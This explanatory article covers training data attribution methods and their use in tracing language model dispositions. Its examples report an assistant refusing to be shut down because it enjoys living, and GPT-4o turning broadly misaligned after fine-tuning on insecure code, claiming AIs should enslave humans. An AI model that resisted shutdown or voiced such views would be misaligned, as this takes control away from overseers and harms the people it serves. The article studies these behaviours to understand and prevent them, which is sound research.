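# Tracing broad model dispositions back to specific training data

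## What it means to trace a disposition to training data

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something a model does. Much of the early work dealt with narrow questions, such as why a classifier gave one input a particular label. Researchers now also apply these methods to the dispositions of language models. A disposition, or trait, is a tendency that appears across many unrelated prompts, such as flattering users or giving reckless advice. A model learns these tendencies from an enormous amount of text, and a developer who dislikes one would want to know which text to change.

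*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examines an example in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and that it must consent before being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes two ways such a reply could arise. If the model splices together passages from its training data, the most influential texts should express nearly the same thoughts as the reply. If those texts share only a theme with the reply, the model has learned something more abstract. The team's findings for its largest model were closer to this second case.

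Finding a plausible source for the reply in the training data does not show that the source had any effect. Any large web crawl, for example, contains a good deal of science fiction about computers that beg for their lives. Even a full explanation of this one reply would not explain a disposition, since the same assistant might agree to be shut down when a user phrases the question differently. Someone who has found the source of the trait can say that removing particular texts from training would make the assistant resist shutdown less often, and by about how much. To make that claim precise, researchers have to settle which training they mean, how they measure the frequency of resistance, and what comparison they are making.

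### The stages of training

An assistant is trained in several rounds, each with its own data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has an unusually complete public record because the institute released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every round. Many developers who publish their models' weights do not release the pretraining data.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic PDFs and similar text, adjusting its weights to predict each next token. Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to prepare it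 for long documents. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to train the model to favor the preferred response over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, called rollouts, and a reward for each rollout makes similar responses more or less likely.

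A trait could enter at any of these stages, or one stage could introduce it and another bring it out. The stages also overlap in content. The Olmo team deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the midtraining mix, so the model is trained on assistant-like text well before post-training. In the shutdown example, the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues ran their calculations on pretrained models and could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. If a handful of fine-tuning dialogues had been the main cause, the search would have missed them.

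The obvious way to test whether a text contributed to a disposition is to retrain the model without it, but this is too expensive to do for every suspect text. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, with roughly 47 of those days spent on the stages before post-training. The team puts the cost at $2.75 million.

Most experiments therefore start from a finished model and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples, often with a cheap method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter, in each layer. Where a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer uses

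$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. Only $A$ and $B$ change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters and a third of the memory. That makes a dozen retraining runs affordable, and attribution methods have far fewer parameters to deal with. The price is a narrower question. A LoRA experiment can show which fine-tuning examples brought a trait out of a given model, but it leaves open what in pretraining made the model ready to acquire it.

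### How researchers measure a trait

Since a disposition appears across many prompts, researchers measure it as a rate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models gave harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions. They asked eight open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled answers at temperature 1, which keeps the model's normal randomness. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm. A similar judge checked coherence so that gibberish would not be counted as harmful.

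Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used a larger set of 44 prompts, with ten answers each. Some prompts ask for opinions about humans and AI, others for help with a pan of burning oil or with boredom. Their judge, Qwen 3 32B, rates alignment with human values from 0 to 9, and an answer below 3 counts as misaligned. Its scores correlate at about 0.9 with those of a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge's instructions mention a concern that the model might harm humans, which could bias the scores, but the team saw little change when they removed that sentence.

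Such a rate is still imprecise. With 440 answers and a misalignment rate near 45%, which the fine-tuned models in this study reached, the standard error is over two percentage points even if all the answers are independent, and ten answers to the same question are not. A five-point difference between two single models is weak evidence of anything. The rate also depends on the questions and the answer format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions, and Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate in every model they had trained on insecure code. A figure like "20% misaligned" therefore applies to a particular set of prompts, answer format and judge.

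### Attribution as a counterfactual

With a rate in hand, the claim about the source becomes a comparison between two training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give a compact definition. Take a pool of $n$ possible training examples and give each one a weight $w_i$. A weight of 0 leaves the example out, a weight of 1 includes it normally, and any other positive value multiplies its share of the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Let $\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{w})$ be the model that training produces from those weights, and let $\phi$ be a measurement on the finished model. Then

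$$f(\mathbf{w}) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{w}))$$

goes straight from the choice of data to the measured behaviour. If $\phi$ is the rate at which an assistant resists shutdown, the contribution of a set of documents is the difference between $f$ with those documents at weight 1 and $f$ with them at weight 0. Adding new documents or doubling the weight of old ones fits the same scheme.

Computing $f$ directly requires retraining the model. Attribution methods try to predict the value of $f$ without retraining. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) also describes the task as predicting what the same model would have done after training on a different dataset.

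The definition applies to sets of examples as well as to single examples, and for traits the two can have very different effects. Suppose the training data contains a thousand stories about frightened computers, and any one of them is enough to teach the model the same lesson. Removing one story would change nothing, but removing all of them might change a great deal. A near-zero effect would be the correct result for each story, but it doesn't follow that stories of this kind don't matter.

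Randomness complicates the comparison further. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any prediction $\hat{f}$ accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f}-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

A better method can shrink the first term, but the second comes from randomness in the training run, which attribution to data can't explain. Most methods therefore predict how a new model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting weights and the order of the data, which removes the second term and lets them study one specific model. This is what someone needs when investigating an assistant that already pleads not to be shut down, whereas a developer choosing data for the next model needs the average.

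Averages across training runs can also hide effects. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict the whole spread of outcomes across runs. In a small curve-fitting task, they found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the results vary far more between retraining runs. Similarly, a dataset that makes the model hostile in one run out of twenty could barely change its average hostility, but a developer would still want to know about it.

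### Resemblance and cause

The word "attribution" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports what the model wrote, as a citation does, and contributive if training on it helped cause the output. A corroborative source need not be in the training data.

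Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the texts that state a fact with the texts that most influence a model's prediction of it. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences using keyword search (BM25) and their own attribution method, TrackStar. Keyword search put a sentence stating the fact in its top ten for 77% of the facts, against 50% for TrackStar. The team then gave an 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on each retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences from the keyword search raised it by 0.41% on average, sentences known to state the fact by 0.52%, and TrackStar's choices by 0.90%. When they searched the model's actual training corpus, the increases were 0.83% for keyword search and 2.11% for TrackStar.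 Some of the influential texts have a clear connection to the fact. For a question about one man's native language, for example, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others seem irrelevant. These figures are indirect evidence about causes, because the team added a training step to a finished model instead of removing a text before training. They show that the text a reader would pick is often not the one that influences the model most, although the team found that the two were more closely aligned in larger models.

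Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same problem with a trait. They had identified features in the internal activations of several models that make harmful behaviour more or less frequent when researchers turn them up or down. When they matched those features against one million web documents, they found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that the team generated from the same content did. The experiment does not show why. The stories may never have been a cause, a story about a villain may teach something different from an example of an assistant behaving like one, or a short fine-tuning run may be a poor substitute for including the text in pretraining.

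### Why a disposition is harder to trace than a fact

With facts, researchers at least have something definite to look for. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced the task of fact tracing. Some of the facts were invented, so the researchers knew which examples had taught them to the model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, similarly plants errors in the training data. In one corrupted example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. The test removes the ten top-ranked examples for each planted error, retrains the model and counts how often it still gives the false answer.

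Unlike a fact, a disposition has no sentence in the training data that states it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that a sycophantic reply can take many forms, and no single one captures sycophancy. A researcher who traces only one reply tends to get back training examples that share its wording. A disposition can also have many more sources than a fact. In the Wikipedia collection that Chang and colleagues searched, an average of 2.5 sentences stated each fact. Flattery could draw on fan mail, product reviews, customer-service scripts and thousands of example dialogues, each with an effect too small to detect against the noise between training runs.

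The training data behind a disposition may also be about something other than the behaviour it produces. The usual test case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, which Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code had no comparable effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. The team hypothesizes that the model generalizes from the intent the examples imply as well as from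 their content. This case is useful for testing attribution methods because the bad data are known, are few enough to retrain on, and look nothing like the behaviour they produce. A commercial assistant's traits rarely come from one labelled file, so success on this case is only a minimum requirement for a method.

### The steps of an attribution study

Paulo and colleagues worked in the usual order. They first fine-tuned models with rank-32 LoRA adapters on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, and then asked which examples did the most to make the models misaligned in general.

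1. Describe the trait. The judged rate tells researchers whether the trait is present, but most scoring methods need a query: a differentiable quantity or a vector that stands for the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the misaligned model and weighted each by how far its judge score lay from the average for that question. Harmful and harmless answers then pull in opposite directions, and what they have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

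2. Score the data. An attribution method gives every training example a number for its estimated effect on the query. The team compared a version of influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight, with a cheaper measure of how closely an example's gradient (the change it would make to the weights) aligns with that of the query.

3. Read the ranking. Researchers look at the top and bottom examples and ask what sets them apart. Here an LLM judge rated the advice on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence, to see whether any of them accounted for the scores. A pattern at this stage is a hypothesis, and a persuasive one can still be false.

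4. Retrain. The team removed the highest-scoring 20% of the examples and trained again, then did the same for the lowest-scoring 20%. Each condition had twelve runs, from four random initializations and three data orders. The comparison that matters is with a random-removal baseline, in which the same amount of data goes at random, because a smaller dataset can change a model whichever examples are missing.

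## How influence functions estimate the effect of one document

Influence functions score a training document by estimating how the model would differ if that document had counted for slightly more or less during training. They use calculus to make this estimate without retraining the model. Statisticians began developing them in the 1970s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model, often on tiny datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

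### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model has parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), and $L(z,\theta)$ is its loss on a training example $z$. In the ideal case, training finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize the average loss over all $N$ examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

If we give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimizes $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and the best parameters become a function of that weight, $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$. Setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it, while $\epsilon=+1/N$ adds a second copy.

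At a minimum the loss has zero slope in every direction, so for any small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

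Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the loss curves around $\theta^\star$. It remains to get from the parameters to the behaviour. If $f(\theta)$ is a measurement of the behaviour, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the estimated effect of removing the example.

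The factor on the right is the gradient for the example $z$. A training step on $z$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The worse the model predicts the example, the larger this gradient tends to be, so outliers can have a lot of influence.

The factor on the left is the query gradient, which shows what parameter changes would increase the measured behaviour, $f$. Grosse and colleagues took $f$ to be the log-probability of one chosen reply, such as the refusal to be shut down, given its prompt. Measuring a trait requires an $f$ that covers many replies.

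The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients in the formula, and Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. One example can move the parameters far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply, because moving them there would badly hurt the fit to other data. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, an example with a gradient along the first direction moves the parameters 1/100 as far as an example with an equally large gradient along the second.

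Rare kinds of training examples can influence a prediction far more than other examples do. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission from the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, only four of whom were children. When the model made a wrong prediction for a child in the test set, those four were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### A worked example

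Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss $L(z,\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ gives their mean, 3. At that point the gradient for the 6 is $3-6=-3$, and the second derivative of the average loss is 1. The influence of the 6 on the fit is therefore $-1\times(-3)=3$. Removing the 6 corresponds to $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, so the estimated shift is $-0.75$. The true shift is $-1$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

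The formula falls short because it replaces a curve with a straight line. The exact solution here is

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\frac{3+6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},\qquad\text{a shift of}\qquad \frac{3\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},$$

while the influence function keeps only the slope at zero, $3\epsilon$. It ignores the fact that removing the 6 also removes a quarter of the curvature, which leaves less resistance from the other numbers. Dividing $-0.75$ by the remaining curvature of 0.75 gives the correct $-1$. The straight line also makes adding and removing exact opposites. A second 6 should raise the fit by 0.75 according to the formula, but the true rise is 0.6.

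Curvature in the measurement $f$ adds to the error. If $f$ is the loss on a new number, 5, the predicted increase from removing the 6 is 1.5, but the actual increase is 2.5.

The missing curvature hardly matters for a single document among millions, but it matters more for groups. The 3 has zero gradient, so the formula again predicts a shift of $-0.75$ for removing the 3 and the 6 together, but the true shift is $-1.5$. In this example, removing a share $p$ of the data makes the true shift $1/(1-p)$ times the estimate. Even for a model this simple, removing the top 20% of a fine-tuning set, as Paulo and colleagues did, would make the true shift 1.25 times the estimate.

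### What changes for a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum and that the Hessian can be inverted. Neither is true of a large network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

A network usually has many equally good solutions. Suppose we fit the four numbers with $a+b$ instead of a single parameter. Any pair that adds up to 3 is now optimal, so the loss is flat along the line where $a$ rises as $b$ falls, and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. With a very small $\lambda$, the formula predicts that removing the 6 changes $a$ and $b$ by about $-0.375$ each. This is the smallest change to the two parameters that shifts the fit by $-0.75$,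 because damping in effect penalizes movement away from the trained parameters.

Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. Suppose the single-parameter fit stopped at 2.5. Continuing without the 6 would lower it to 2, a change of $-0.5$, but continuing with all four numbers would raise it to 3. The 6 therefore makes a difference of 1, half of which is hidden by the effect of longer training.

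Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the damped formula estimates under these conditions. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If training stopped at parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution to

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

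The Bregman divergence $D_i$ grows as the model's output on example $i$ moves away from its output at $\theta^s$. For the squared loss above, it is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The last term is the damping. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to do worse (or better) on one document while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. For the fit that stopped at 2.5, with no damping, removing the 6 in this way produces a change of $-1.17$, while the influence formula gives $-0.88$.

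The matching formula replaces $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)\approx-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ is always invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) presents this formula as the exact influence on the PBRF rather than an approximate influence on the retrained model.

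These two targets can differ greatly. Bae and colleagues trained small classifiers on images of handwritten digits and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. For a simple fully connected network, the influence estimates correlated at $-0.55$ with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with further training from the finished model, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81.

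Removing a single random example has such a small effect that it is hard to test an estimate against it. Removing a larger group gives a clearer signal, but Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation grows sharply as more examples are removed. Grosse and colleagues expect the PBRF to miss large reorganizations during training, because it stays close to the final parameters. If a set of documents gave a model some trait by changing the course of early training, influence scores might not show it.

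### Approximating the Hessian with K-FAC and EK-FAC

For a model with a billion parameters, $G$ has $10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix by using LiSSA, an algorithm that approximates the product of $G^{-1}$ and a given vector through repeated small corrections. LiSSA can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead built an approximation of $G$ that is easy to invert.

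They started from K-FAC, a method for speeding up training introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015). K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of $G$ for each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that block still has about 280 trillion entries.

K-FAC shrinks the block by using the structure of a layer's gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, and $s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient of the weight matrix is then $s\,a^\top$, so the slope for each weight is one input times one output gradient. The block of $G$ averages the products of all pairs of these slopes. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, and averages them separately:

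$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so one can invert $A$ and $S$, which have about 34 million entries in total, instead of a matrix with 280 trillion. To apply the inverse to the layer's part of a query gradient, arranged as a matrix $V$, one computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

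George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, improved on this with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC. A curvature matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and a curvature along each one, its eigenvalue. In K-FAC every eigenvalue has to be the product of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $S$. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each:

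$$G_\ell\approx(Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top.$$

The matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the measured curvatures. Damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$. George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC is always at least as close to the true block as K-FAC is, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. They note that this does not guarantee a better result after inversion.

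Language models add a complication, because each layer processes every token in a document and the gradients at different tokens are related. Grosse and colleagues estimated $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then measured $\Lambda$ using gradients summed over the whole sequence. They applied the method only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers as fixed, so the scores leave out anything the model learned in those layers, which move information between tokens.

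Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it once per model, and each new query then needs only some matrix multiplications. On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's scores matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and both matched it better than a plain dot product of gradients.

Most of the remaining computation goes to the training documents, because each candidate needs its own gradient. Computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that overlapped most with the query in distinctive words, but this misses any influence from sequences that share a theme with the query but few words. As an alternative, they scored many queries in a single pass over unfiltered data, compressing the query gradients enough to hold hundreds in memory with little loss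 of accuracy.

### TracIn and the path of training

A simpler approach leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up how much the loss on a query $z'$ fell at each step that used the training example $z$. If the steps are small, this is approximately

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

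where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the steps that used $z$. When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step on $z$ also reduces the loss on $z'$. Nobody saves the parameters at every step, so the practical version adds up the same product over a few checkpoints.

TracIn measures an example's contribution along the path that training took, which can differ from the effect of removing it. If we fit the four numbers again, starting from 0 and taking two steps with a learning rate of 0.5 on the average loss, the fit moves to 1.5 and then to 2.25. The 6's contributions to these two steps add up to 1.31. If we repeat the run with the 6 at weight zero, the fit ends at 1.22, which is only 1.03 lower. Without the 6, the first step is shorter, so the other numbers move the fit further in the second.

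Pruthi and colleagues argue that their measure, TracIn, is better when the data contains near-copies. If a trait comes from a thousand interchangeable stories, TracIn can give every story a positive score, although that score does not measure the effect of deleting the story.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with one example per step, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues extend the formula to batches and say other optimizers need a modified version. The method requires computing one gradient per example at every checkpoint.

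The choice of checkpoint also affects how accurate the scores are. In a digit classifier, scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than scores from the last checkpoint, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. Researchers who have only the finished model are in effect using TracIn with its last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suspect that relying on the last checkpoint weakens the scores for very common facts, which models learn early. A trait learned early in pretraining could be hard to trace for the same reason.

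### Compressing gradients with TRAK and TrackStar

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so researchers cannot store one for every document. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. The scores depend on the dot products between gradients, which this random projection roughly preserves.

TRAK treats the network as linear in its parameters near the end of training. For a classifier, this turns the problem into logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good approximation of the effect of leaving out one example. The scores for a query $z$ are

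$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q.$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the query's compressed gradient, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of the training examples. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. $Q$ is a diagonal matrix that weights each training example by one minus the probability the model assigns to its correct answer, so examples the model has already learned count for less. The original logistic-regression formula also divides by a term that corrects for the lost curvature, the same correction that turned $-0.75$ into $-1$. Park and colleagues dropped this term after finding it made little difference.

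TRAK then averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and shrinks small scores to zero. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in training. TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as a method that needs thousands of trained models, while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It still needs a handful of extra training runs, which rules it out for pretraining.

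TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, needs only one trained model. It converts each gradient into

$$g(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and then scales the result to length one. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ evens out parameters whose gradients are usually large, using estimates that the optimizer has already made during training. $P$ is a random projection down to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ approximates the Hessian in this smaller space. The team builds $R$ partly from the queries' own gradients, which reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as a fill-in-the-blank sentence pattern. The score is the dot product of the two scaled vectors.

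The team computes each document's vector once and reuses it for later queries. The vectors for the 365 million passages that the 8-billion-parameter model trained on take up 87 terabytes. Longer vectors would have given better results for that model, but the team ran out of memory.

### Differentiating through the whole run with MAGIC

The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom treats the whole training run as one long calculation and computes the derivative of the final measurement with respect to every example's weight. It does not assume that training reached a minimum. In the two-step run above, the derivative accounts for the stronger pull in the second step when the first step is shorter. The predicted effect of removing the 6 is $-0.94$, and the true effect is $-1.03$. The remaining error again comes from using a straight-line approximation.

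To get this accuracy, researchers need the starting parameters, the order of the data and the optimizer settings. Training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, or the derivative poorly predicts the effect of removing an example. The calculation works backwards through the run and needs the model's state at every step. There are too many states to store, so it saves some and repeats parts of training to recompute the rest. One backward pass scores every training example, but for only one query, and it takes more compute than the original training run. This is practical for a short LoRA fine-tune but impossible for an outsider studying a released model with no training record.

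### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with random sampling. They take many small random steps around the trained parameters, favoring places where the training loss is low, and record the loss on each training example and each query along the way. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together, giving more weight to one should also reduce the loss on the other. The score is a negative covariance:

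$$\text{BIF}(z,f)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

In the four-number example, where $f$ is the fitted value, this predicts a shift of $-0.75$ when the weight on the 6 falls from one to zero, the same as the classical formula. In a network the two predictions can differ, because the covariance also depends on aspects of the loss that its second derivatives don't capture. A penalty for moving away from the trained parameters keeps the samples close to them, much as damping does.

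The method works with any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers. The method requires no fitting stage, but it has to compute the loss on all the training examples and queries for every sample. According to Kreer and colleagues, it takes less compute than EK-FAC for a few queries or for scoring individual tokens, but EK-FAC takes less when many queries can reuse the same fit.

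The accuracy of a sampling-based estimate depends on how well the samples cover the region around the trained model, which is hard to ensure for a neural network. Researchers also have no settled rule for choosing how close the samples should stay to that model, and the choice changes what they are estimating.

### Why large gradients can dominate a ranking

A dot product depends on the size of the two gradients as well as on how well they line up:

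$$q\cdot g=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. For a given query, $\lVert q\rVert$ is the same for every document. Suppose one document has a gradient of size 100 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query, and another has a gradient of size 10 and a cosine of 0.4. The first scores 50% more than if it had matched perfectly with a gradient of only $3.3$, and it beats the second by 5 to 4 even though it barely lines up with the query at all.

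The dot product favors documents with large gradients. Long documents benefit because a document's gradient is the sum of the gradients at its tokens, and so does text that the model predicts badly, whatever its subject. When Chang and colleagues ranked web passages by dot product, long and irrelevant ones often came out on top. In a test with one extra training step, the top-ranked passages raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.04% on average. Scaling every gradient to length one, so that the score depends only on the angle, raised the average increase to 1.95%, close to the full TrackStar method's 2.11%.

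A related correction takes curvature into account. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, traced grammatical preferences in small language models with the score

$$r(z)=\frac{q^\top B\,g}{\sqrt{g^\top B\,g}},$$

where $B$ is the damped EK-FAC inverse. The denominator is the size of the example's gradient after adjusting for curvature. Retraining without the sentences they selected this way hurt the targeted grammar more than removing similar random sentences did, although this supports the procedure as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the denominator. In the Bayesian method, Kreer and colleagues get a similar benefit by using correlations in place of covariances.

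Normalizing also changes what the score estimates, from how much a document changes the behaviour to how much it does so relative to its effect on the model overall. A long document with a large effect can therefore rank lower, and adding up normalized scores no longer predicts the effect of removing a group of documents. Normalizing makes sense for finding relevant documents, but researchers need the original scores to predict the size of a change.

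Scaling a document's total gradient does not fix problems inside the document, such as repeated text. Chang and colleagues still found repetitive pages near the top of the rankings. One page, which repeated a notice about the languages it was available in, ranked third for a question that the model had wrongly answered with "English". Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens often looked unrelated to the query. They left the most extreme cases out of their examples and could not tell whether those cases were errors in the method or real effects of the training data.

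## Describing a disposition so that it can be attributed

An influence function estimates how training examples affect a quantity $f$ that the researcher chooses. If $f$ is the log-probability of one reply, the method ranks training examples by how much they made that exact reply more likely. A better approximation of the Hessian makes this ranking more accurate, but the ranking still applies only to that reply. To trace a disposition, the researcher needs an $f$ that measures the disposition and as little else as possible.

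### What the loss on one reply measures

The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too:

$$\nabla f=\sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

When a model flatters someone about a business plan, only a few tokens in its response express the flattery. The rest reflect the topic, word choice, layout and ordinary fluent English. A training example that makes any of these other tokens more likely gets a higher attribution score, even if it has no effect on flattery.

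Kowal and colleagues, for example, asked a fine-tuned model about getting revenge, and its violent answer also touched on identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features that people can often interpret, and added up each group's influence on the answer. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. When they instead measured influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents "evil", the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is a single answer chosen as an illustration. The paper also reports that the top group for the "evil" direction scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group for the answer, but the two scores measure different quantities, so the ratio means little.

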